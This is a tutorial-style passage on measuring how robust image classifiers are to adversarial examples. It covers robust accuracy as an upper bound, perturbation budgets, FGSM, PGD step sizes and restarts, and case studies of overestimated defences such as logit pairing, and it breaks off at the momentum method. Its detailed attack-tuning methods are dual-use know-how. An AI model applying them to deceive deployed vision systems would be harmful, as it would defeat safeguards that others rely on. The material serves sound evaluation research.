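# Testing whether an image classifier's robustness holds across different adversarial attacks

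## What robust accuracy means and why attacks give only an upper bound

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an early demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted every pixel value in a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and this changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time, gave it. Many groups have since published defences, which are training methods or network designs meant to withstand such changes, but other groups have broken most of them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, attribute much of this to the difficulty of testing a defence properly.

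Researchers usually score a defence by its robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change them within agreed limits. Nobody can compute that share exactly for a network of practical size. Published figures come from running particular attacks and can be far too high.

### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

To a classifier, an image $x$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes one raw score for each of $K$ classes, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and predicts the class with the largest. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training also needs a single number for how bad an answer is, the loss, and the common choice is cross-entropy. For an image whose correct class is $y$,

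$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The loss is near zero when the correct class has almost all the probability, and it grows as that class loses probability. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss. Most attacks leave $\theta$ alone and adjust $x$ to raise it.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define adversarial examples for an image that the classifier labels correctly. An altered version of that image is an adversarial example if it is still a valid image, lies within a distance ε of the original, and receives a different label from the classifier. The validity and distance conditions define the threat model, which is the set of changes the attacker can make, and ε is the perturbation budget. The definition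 does not involve the loss. Attacks raise the loss to get a wrong label, but they can raise it a good deal without getting one.

### Measuring the size of a change

Measuring distance requires a norm, and four are in use. CIFAR-10, the most common test bed, consists of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. The table applies each norm to two possible changes to such an image.

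| Norm | What it measures | All 3,072 values moved by 8/255 | One value moved by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | How many values changed | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the sizes of the changes | 96.4 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | The largest single change | 0.031 | 0.5 |

The usual CIFAR-10 setting is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software divides them by 255 before passing them to the network. An ε of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change every value in the image at once, raising or lowering each one independently by up to 8 levels. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, because pixel values can't go below 0.

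*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses this budget and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. For the larger ImageNet photographs, it uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Under the CIFAR-10 budgets, the first change in the table fits the ℓ∞ limit but is more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The second just fits the ℓ2 limit but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither threat model contains the other, so a result in one norm does not carry over to the other.

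RobustBench uses budgets that earlier researchers chose so that no allowed change should alter what the image shows. Much larger budgets make no sense. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into a plain grey square.

Papers state the perturbation budget ε on different scales, which causes mistakes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the CIFAR-10 budget as ε = 8, measured in pixel levels. Croce and Hein list some models at ε = 0.031, a little less than 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their 0.1 is not a tenth of the original pixel range. If an attack runs on rescaled images, the budget has to be rescaled as well.

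### What the attacker can see

A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients. A gradient-free attack uses only the model's outputs, which may be all the class scores or just the predicted label. An attacker who has the parameters can also run the model and read its outputs, so a white-box evaluation should count the successes of both kinds of attack.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum, in which the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. It also argues that one defence is not more robust than another just because finding adversarial examples takes ten seconds instead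 of one.

### The fast gradient sign method and adversarial training

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry for each pixel value: the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

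The attack then clips any value outside the valid range to the nearest end of that range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no ℓ∞ attack could do better than FGSM, because each value would affect the loss separately and FGSM would already change each one as harmfully as ε allows. FGSM is also the best ℓ∞ attack on logistic regression, a linear two-class model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

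The loss surface of a deep network is curved, so a single long step can land on an input that the network still classifies correctly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps and returns to the allowed set after each one.

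Adversarial training, the most durable family of defences so far, trains the network on adversarial examples that an attack generates as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers,

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right],$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is ordinary training against the result. Since nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, an attack stands in for it. A poor stand-in spoils the training. With FGSM in the inner loop and a large budget, Mądry and colleagues got networks that had overfitted to FGSM and had no robustness at all against PGD.

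### True and measured robust accuracy

Take $n$ test images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct classes $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and let $c(x)$ be the class the model predicts. Write $S_\varepsilon(x_i)$ for the changes within the budget that leave a valid image. True robust accuracy is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\, c(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{for every } \delta \in S_\varepsilon(x_i) \,\right],$$

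where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. No change at all is an allowed change, so an image that the model gets wrong to begin with already counts as a failure. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, use the same definition.

Now run a set of attacks $A$, and let $a(x_i)$ be the allowed image that attack $a$ returns. Measured robust accuracy is

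$$\hat{R}_A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\, c(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and } c(a(x_i)) = y_i \ \text{for every } a \in A \,\right].$$

The first formula requires the model to be correct on every allowed image, while the second requires this only for the original and a handful of others. Any image that meets the first requirement also meets the second, so $R(\varepsilon) \le \hat{R}_A(\varepsilon)$ whatever the attacks are. Some papers instead give an attack's success rate among correctly classified images. Measured robust accuracy is then clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the model gets right, multiplied by one minus that rate. For example, 87.3% clean accuracy and a 47.5% success rate give a measured robust accuracy of 45.8%.

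A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image within the budget, no matter how the attacker found the altered version. Anyone can check that the altered image is valid and within the budget, then run the classifier once and see the wrong label.

A failed attack does not prove that an image has no adversarial example. With ε = 8/255, most CIFAR-10 pixel values can take 17 integer values, which allows up to 17 to the power 3,072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits. A PGD run of 1,000 steps checks about a thousand of them. Random sampling is also likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries, for which a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. The RobustBench paper notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no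 known method stays fast as the network grows.

Sampling error can make both clean and robust accuracy too high or too low, and it shrinks as more images are tested. But measured robust accuracy also counts images as robust when the attack missed their adversarial examples, and testing more images does not correct this overestimate. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) described the same problem in terms of loss in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They called the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss an attack achieves the model's "obscurity" to that attack. The overestimate can make up most of the measured accuracy. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, kept 75% accuracy under the attacks in its original evaluation but less than 10% under Uesato et al.'s attacks, at the same perturbation budget.

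Adding an attack to $A$ adds a condition that each image must meet, so measured robust accuracy can fall or stay the same but never rise, provided the images and budget don't change and the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. RobustBench leaves out randomised classifiers partly because robust accuracy needs a different definition for them. Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% clean accuracy for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. At ε = 8 pixel levels, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM alone, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. All of these are valid upper bounds on the network's true robust accuracy, but only the lowest is worth quoting. Counting an image as broken when any of the attacks breaks it could lower the figure further.

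How much a further attack lowers the measured robust accuracy depends on the model. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet models from RobustBench, plain PGD typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy given by RobustBench's ensemble of attacks. But those models had already been through a strong public test, so we can't assume the gap would be as small for a newly proposed defence.

### How a comparison can come out backwards

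Upper bounds are most misleading when they are used to compare defences. Suppose two defences are tested on the same 1,000 images. Defence A still classifies 600 correctly under attack, so its measured robust accuracy is 60%. But the attacks missed adversarial examples for 200 of those images, so its true robust accuracy is 40%. Defence B classifies 520 correctly, or 52%, and the attacks missed adversarial examples for only 20 of them, so its true robust accuracy is 50%. A therefore scores 8 points higher than B in the test, although its true robust accuracy is 10 points lower.

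The evaluator sees only the 60% and the 52%, and knows from them only that A is at most 60% robust and B at most 52%, so either model could be the more robust one. A better attack that lowered A's accuracy to 45% would reverse the ranking. The new ranking would be correct, but the evaluator still could not prove it, because B's 52% would still be only an upper bound. Proving that B is more robust requires a lower bound for B that is higher than an upper bound for A. Lower bounds come from certification, a separate family of methods that rule out adversarial examples by proof.

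Reported robust accuracies have ranked published defences in the wrong order. A CIFAR-10 model by Wang and Zhang was reported at 66.9% and one by Carmon and colleagues at 62.5%. Croce and Hein attacked both with AutoAttack, their fixed ensemble of four attacks, and measured 26.93% and 59.53% respectively. Using the same single attack on both models would not have been enough to prevent the error. One of the four attacks, a PGD variant that maximises cross-entropy, left accuracies of 69.62% and 61.74% when run alone, which still ranks Wang and Zhang's model first.

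### The robustness curve

The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget ε. At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, and it cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

Each image contributes a single number to the true curve: the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call that change $\delta^\star(x)$ and write the curve as the share of images for which it is larger than the budget,

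$$\rho^\star(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\, \lVert \delta^\star(x_i) \rVert_p > \varepsilon \,\right],$$

where $p$ names the norm and an image that the model already gets wrong has a distance of zero.

PGD and other fixed-budget attacks only search for an adversarial example within a given ε. One run therefore gives one point on the curve of robust accuracy against ε, and *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) notes that the attack must be run again for every other ε. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search over ε for each image, which takes less computation.

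A minimum-norm attack searches directly for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. It returns a distance for each image, and these distances determine the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. Suppose the distances for five images are 0, 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 12/255. Clean accuracy is 80%, because the image at distance 0 is already misclassified. Three distances exceed 4/255, so robust accuracy there is 60%, and two exceed 8/255, so it falls to 40%. The attack may miss a smaller change, so each distance is at least as large as the true minimum, and the measured curve is still only an upper bound on the true one at every ε.

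### What to state before running an attack

A robustness claim is testable only if someone else can tell what would refute it. A complete claim would be that, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the classifier has a true robust accuracy of at least 50% under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, against an attacker who has the weights, knows how the defence works and accepts any wrong label. Valid adversarial examples or misclassifications of the unmodified images, covering more than 5,000 images in total, would refute it. "The model scores 52% under PGD" only reports the result of one experiment, so no later attack can contradict it.

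A robustness claim must state the norm and budget because they determine which attacks count. In Carlini and colleagues' example, a defence claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, and an attack breaks it with ℓ∞ changes of less than 0.1. That result is useful, but it refutes the claim only if the changes also fit the ℓ2 limit. The attacker's knowledge also determines which attacks count. If a defence claims to withstand only attackers without the weights, a successful white-box attack does not refute that claim.

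The dataset and the test images are separate items, because many evaluations use only part of a test set. Croce and Hein attacked the full test sets except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images, and they warn that some of the published figures they compare against come from subsets. At a robust accuracy near 50%, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 95% margin of error of about ±3 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 has about ±1 point. A gain of 2 points on 1,000 images may therefore be due only to which images were sampled. The list of images should also be fixed before the first attack runs, since leaving out images after seeing which attacks succeed raises the score without changing the classifier.

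## Choosing the step size, number of steps and restarts for PGD

PGD is usually the first attack in a robustness evaluation. The evaluator must choose how far each step moves, how many steps to take and how many times to restart from a new point. Poor choices can make measured robust accuracy tens of percentage points too high, and the output looks the same as that of a good run.

### The update and the projection

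PGD returns to the allowed set after each step by projection, which replaces the image with the nearest one in that set. In the ℓ∞ norm, with step size α, the update is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\infty\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right).$$

The ℓ∞ projection treats each pixel value separately. If $x_i$ is the original value and $z_i$ the value after the step,

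$$\Pi_\infty(z)_i = \min\left\{\max\{z_i,\; x_i - \varepsilon,\; 0\},\; x_i + \varepsilon,\; 1\right\}.$$

If the budget is 8 levels and a pixel value has moved from 100 to 107, a step of 2 would take it to 109, and the projection would bring it back to 108.

For ℓ2, Croce and Hein use the gradient divided by its own length instead of its sign, so that every step covers a distance α however small the gradient is:

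$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_2\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_2}\right).$$

If the total change δ is now longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to $\varepsilon \, \delta / \lVert \delta \rVert_2$. With a budget of 0.5, for example, it multiplies a change of length 0.6 by about 0.83. Most code then clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping never moves a value farther from the original, so the image stays within the budget.

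The number in PGD-10, PGD-20 or PGD-100 is the number of steps. The name doesn't specify the step size, the loss, the number of restarts, or whether the attack began at the original image or at a random point near it. Two papers that report "PGD-20" may have run attacks of quite different strength, so a paper should list all of these settings with its results.

### Covering the budget

In ℓ∞, no pixel value can move further than α in one step. After $T$ steps from the original image, no value has changed by more than $\alpha T$. Ten steps of 0.5/255 therefore reach 5/255 at most. An evaluator who runs them with ε = 8/255 has really tested a budget of 5/255. Starting from the original image, an attack needs at least

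$$\alpha T \ge \varepsilon.$$

A random start raises the requirement to $\alpha T \ge 2\varepsilon$, because a perturbation value that starts at −8/255 has to move 16/255 to reach +8/255. With ten steps of 0.5/255, only values that start at +3/255 or above can reach +8/255, which is about 31% of them if the start is uniform.

*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) used 40 steps of size 2ε/40, which is just enough to cross the whole range from −ε to +ε for any ε. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. Those steps add up to 0.4, which is enough to reach either limit from the original image but less than the 0.6 needed to cross from one limit to the other. Their CIFAR-10 attacks used steps of 2 levels with ε = 8 levels, so 7 steps added up to 14 levels and 20 steps to 40.

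These are minimum figures, since the gradient's sign often changes along the way. A value that goes up in 12 of 20 steps and down in the other 8 ends only four steps from where it began. Carlini and colleagues say that the number of steps an attack needs is generally proportional to the budget ε and inversely proportional to the step size. Someone who doubles ε to draw a robustness curve should therefore double the step size or the number of steps.

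### Checking convergence

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of steps for at least a few inputs, adding steps until the curve flattens. They also suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves.

It is best to plot both the highest loss found so far, averaged over images, and the share of images not yet misclassified. The second curve must count a success at any step, because an image can be misclassified at one step and classified correctly again at a later one. Doldo and colleagues note that the standard PGD code in three widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, does not check for success during the run. An evaluator who tests only the image from the last step can miss earlier successes.

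Either the average loss or the accuracy under attack can level off while the other is still changing. The loss may keep rising because the attack is making the model more confident in wrong answers, which doesn't lower accuracy. Conversely, a few dozen late failures among 10,000 images barely change the average loss. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared models under a 20-step attack and found that the average loss curves of adversarially trained models looked similar, but the models differed clearly in the step at which each image first failed. On an undefended model, most images failed at the first update. On a model trained with ε = 0.1, failures were scattered through the run, and on a model trained with ε = 0.2, many images survived the whole attack. Plotting a histogram of first failures from the same run takes little extra computation. If images are still failing at steps 18,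 19 and 20, the attack was too short. The histogram needs a separate bar for surviving images so that they aren't mistaken for failures at the last step.

The evaluator should then repeat all of this at several step sizes, for example ε/10, ε/4, ε and 2ε. They can stop adding steps when loss and accuracy are flat at every step size, and can count an attack on an image as successful if any run succeeded. When the step size is very small, the accuracy curve may look flat simply because the attack has hardly moved. With α = ε/100, for example, twenty steps move the image at most ε/5.

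### Plateaus caused by the step size

A loss curve can also flatten because the step size is too large. Suppose all but one of an image's pixel values have settled at their limits, and the loss is highest when the remaining value is raised by 3 levels. Starting from 0 with steps of 2 levels, PGD goes to 2, then 4, then back to 2, and keeps alternating. The loss curve is flat and doubling the number of steps changes nothing, yet the attack never reaches 3. With steps of half a level, it would reach 3 on the sixth step.

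Doldo and colleagues found that when PGD fails to break an image, it often returns to a point it has already visited. With a fixed step size and a deterministic classifier, it then repeats the same sequence of points forever. They found these cycles on the boundary of the allowed set, and many were only two steps long. Once the attack enters a cycle, more steps from that start at that step size are useless, but another start or step size might still succeed.

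Croce and Hein tested the effect of step size by running PGD for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. They attacked adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models from two groups, using 1,000 test images. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except at the smallest step sizes, which did not give better final results. At every step size, the loss settled below the level reached by a variant of PGD that shrinks its steps during the run. The loss curves were flat for hundreds of iterations, so a convergence check at any single step size would have passed.

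No fixed step size suits every model. Croce and Hein also ran plain PGD on the cross-entropy loss with 100 steps and five restarts at three step sizes. The table gives the measured robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, alongside the AutoAttack result. Two of the models, by Carmon and colleagues and by Wang and Zhang, are the pair whose published figures ranked them in the wrong order. The other two are by Mustafa and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues.

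| Model | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 59.53% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.63% | 69.10% | 61.03% | 26.93% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 0.28% |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 0.26% |

A step of 2ε moves every pixel value to one of its two limits, wherever it was before, so the attack visits only corners of the allowed set. Croce and Hein compare this to an informed random search and think it probably works where a defence has made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps. If the largest step size does much better than moderate ones, the evaluator should suspect gradient masking, in which the gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples that still exist. Even with the best step size, PGD left the accuracy of Wang and Zhang's model 34 points above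 AutoAttack's figure.

Tuning can still make an attack much stronger. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested a defence made of several networks, whose original paper reported 48.4% accuracy. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%. Raising the number of steps to 50 cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Further steps made no difference, so by the usual test the attack had converged. Three runs per image then lowered accuracy to 7%, and an attack that starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original eventually lowered it to 0%.

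### Random restarts

PGD increases the loss from its starting point, and it may get stuck at a low local maximum when another starting point would have led to a misclassification. A random restart repeats the attack from a new random point in the allowed set, and the attack succeeds if any of the runs causes a misclassification.

Let $p$ be the chance that one run from a random start breaks a given image. If the starts are independent, the chance that at least one of $R$ runs succeeds is

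$$1 - (1-p)^R.$$

For images with $p = 0.02$, one run breaks 2% of them, 20 runs break 33% and 100 runs break 87%. By the same formula, if 100 runs all fail on an image, $p$ could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The upper limit on $p$ after $R$ failed runs is about $3/R$, so ruling out a success chance above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 failed runs.

Images differ in $p$, the probability that a single restart breaks them. The first few restarts break the easy images, and accuracy then falls slowly as later restarts break harder ones. Images with $p = 0$ never break under that attack. To estimate how many more images further restarts would break, an evaluator can run all $R$ restarts on a sample of images, without dropping images once they break, and count those that exactly one restart broke. Dividing this count by $R$ gives roughly the number of new images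 in the sample that one more restart would break. For example, if the count is 30 after 100 restarts, the next restart should break about 0.3 new images, and another 100 should break no more than about 30.

Restarts matter more when the final loss varies more between starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but their final losses were tightly grouped, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated peaks with higher loss might exist.

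Ten images are too few to represent a whole test set. Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST results suggest that, for some images, the attack's success does depend on where it starts. Their network kept 93.2% accuracy after one run of 40 steps and 91.8% after one run of 100 steps. Using 20 restarts lowered these figures to 90.4% and 89.3%.

Restarts must be handled differently when the classifier is randomised and can give different answers to the same image. A classifier that gets an image right 99% of the time has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 tries, even if nobody has altered the image. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that a naive series of attacks would count such chance errors as successes. It instead evaluates a randomised defence by estimating the probability of a correct prediction. An evaluator can do something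 similar by saving each candidate image and classifying it many times.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing is the clearest case of a defence that relied on weak PGD settings. It adds a penalty to adversarial training when an image and its adversarial version produce different logits. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) claimed the best white-box accuracy then known on ImageNet, 27.9% at ε = 16/255, against 1.5% for adversarial training. The attacks were targeted, so they had to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class.

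Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model released with the defence. Using the released evaluation code, they found that raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged. With random target classes, this attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model predict the target class 98.6% of the time. When any wrong answer counted as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

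Their plots of the loss around test images explain the difference. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the original image, so PGD needed more steps than on an undefended network. With those extra steps, PGD broke both networks almost completely. Engstrom and colleagues disclose one weakness in the comparison with 27.9%. The defence's developers accepted the result but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

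Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested more models and two related methods that take less computation. Clean logit pairing encourages similar logits for pairs of unmodified images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. For each dataset, they ran PGD once with the default settings, then once with more and larger steps, and then with those settings and many restarts. All figures are for 1,000 test images.

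| Dataset | Budget (levels) | Default run | Longer run | Restarts of the longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5 | 40 steps of 2.55 | 200 steps of 50 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 10 steps of 2 | 400 steps of 4 | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16 | 10 steps of 2 | 400 steps of 4 | 100 |

The attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, used random target classes. The defence's authors had released the Tiny ImageNet model with logit pairing. The measured robust accuracies were as follows.

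| Model | Default run | Longer run | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released model with logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

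Under the default attack, logit squeezing beat adversarial training by 11 points on CIFAR-10, and the released model with logit pairing beat it by 6 points on Tiny ImageNet. Under the strongest attack, adversarial training did better in both comparisons. The default settings overestimated robustness most for the defences that had distorted the loss surface.

Some of the benefit of adversarial logit pairing survived stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on equal parts clean and adversarial images was 7.3% accurate under the strongest attack, and adding logit pairing raised this to 10.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, combining logit pairing with full adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains were real robustness or came from a loss surface that was still too hard for PGD to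 search.

They also plotted the final losses of 10,000 restarts on single MNIST images, using the model trained with clean logit pairing. A loss above $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ guarantees a misclassification, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher one. For some images, only rare starting points led to such a loss. On a defence like this, the final losses are not tightly grouped as Mądry and colleagues observed, and 20 restarts would miss many adversarial examples.

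### Longer runs or more restarts

Each step requires one gradient computation, so 10 runs of 100 steps cost the same as one run of 1,000. Let $p(T)$ be the chance that a run of $T$ steps breaks an image. With $2T$ steps to spend, one long run succeeds with probability $p(2T)$, while two runs of $T$ steps succeed with probability

$$2p(T) - p(T)^2.$$

As a rough rule, restarts are a better use of steps than a longer run when doubling the length of a run would less than double its chance of success. For example, if an evaluator has 1,000 steps per image, and runs on some images succeed 2% of the time within 50 steps and never after that, one run of 1,000 steps breaks 2% of those images, while 20 runs of 50 steps break 33%. But if an image always takes 400 steps to break, the single long run will succeed and all 20 short runs will fail.

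An evaluator can find out which case applies with a small pilot. The evaluator takes a few hundred images that survived the first attack, since the remaining computation will be used on these, then does 20 long runs on each and records the step at which each run first succeeds. With a fixed step size, the first 50 steps of a 1,000-step run are identical to a 50-step run from the same start, so these records give $p(T)$ for every shorter length, and therefore the best way to divide the steps.

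Published results differ on whether longer runs or more restarts lower accuracy more. In Mosbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests of logit squeezing, a longer run with larger steps lowered accuracy by 20 points, and 100 restarts lowered it by only 5 more. On MNIST, restarts cut the same defence's accuracy from 39.0% to 5.0%. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that attacking with 100 steps and no restarts changed accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. In an outside test with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, accuracy was 52.9%. That test used only 1,000 images, and AutoAttack later left accuracy at 54.92% on the full test set, so the choice of images may account for part of the drop. None of these comparisons held the total number of steps fixed.

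Restarts may also have little effect on how models rank. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 image encoders by their response to a 10-step attack, first with one restart and then with five, and found a rank correlation above 0.97. But both attacks used only 10 steps, so a model that takes hundreds of steps to break would look robust in both rankings.

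### Very long attacks and their cost

With enough computation, a PGD-style attack can match a good ensemble of attacks. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) proposed a training method that keeps the loss close to linear around each training image, partly so that a rough loss surface would not hide adversarial examples. The paper reported 52.81% robust accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set at ε = 8/255. Croce and Hein describe the attack behind this figure as a PGD variant with 200 steps and 180 restarts. They measured 52.84% on the same model with the AutoAttack ensemble, a difference of three images out of 10,000.

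The long attack took far more computation than AutoAttack. An image that survives the long attack goes through 36,000 gradient steps, and the 5,281 survivors alone account for about 190 million steps. In AutoAttack, a surviving image goes through 1,900 iterations of gradient-based attacks and 5,000 gradient-free queries.

The choice of loss, as well as the number of steps, contributed to the low figure. Qin and colleagues raised the logit of each wrong class in turn relative to the correct one, rather than maximising cross-entropy, and counted the image as broken if any attempt worked. When Croce and Hein ran plain PGD on the cross-entropy loss of the same model, with 100 steps and five restarts, the best of three step sizes left an accuracy of 55.48%. Changing the step size from ε/4 to ε/10 moved this by 0.02 points, so tuning the step size further would probably not have closed the gap.

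In Qin and colleagues' results, the ranking of models with the same architecture also changed with the strength of the attack. Under a weak 20-step attack, an adversarially trained network scored 57.94% and their own network scored 56.44%. Under their strongest attack, the adversarially trained network scored 49.79% and theirs scored 52.81%.

Much of the computation in a long PGD run is avoidable. Doldo and colleagues observe that at least 1,000 steps have long been recommended, and that an ImageNet test at this setting takes as many gradient computations as 100 epochs of training. Most successful attacks need far fewer steps. On an undefended ImageNet network with ε = 4/255 and a step size of ε/4, the median successful attack took three steps. But some images on defended models are misclassified only after thousands of steps, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

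One way to reduce the number of steps is to stop PGD on an image as soon as it fools the classifier or returns to an earlier point. The program detects a return by storing a hash of every change it has tried. This cut the number of steps by up to 96%, depending on the model, and gave exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run. The reduction was larger on ImageNet than on smaller datasets such as CIFAR-100. The method works only if an attack that returns to an earlier point then repeats the same steps, so it does not work for PGD with momentum, where the next step also depends on earlier ones.

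The steps saved can be used on images the attack has not yet broken. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues against giving every image the same number of iterations, because some are harder to break than others, and suggests giving the hardest ones lower priority when computation is limited. This breaks more images with the same amount of computation. For a final figure on a new defence, however, the evaluator should return to the hard images with new starting points and other step sizes, because these images are the most likely to be counted as robust when a stronger attack would break them.

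## Changing the loss function and adding momentum

A PGD step normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image and doesn't use earlier gradients. An evaluator can add momentum, which combines earlier gradients with the current one, and can also use a different loss, which changes the gradient's direction. Momentum rarely lowers measured robust accuracy by more than one percentage point. A different loss usually lowers it by a few points, but on some models by tens of points.

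### The momentum iterative method

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao et al., 2017) introduced the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), which takes a budget ε, a number of steps $T$ and a decay factor μ.

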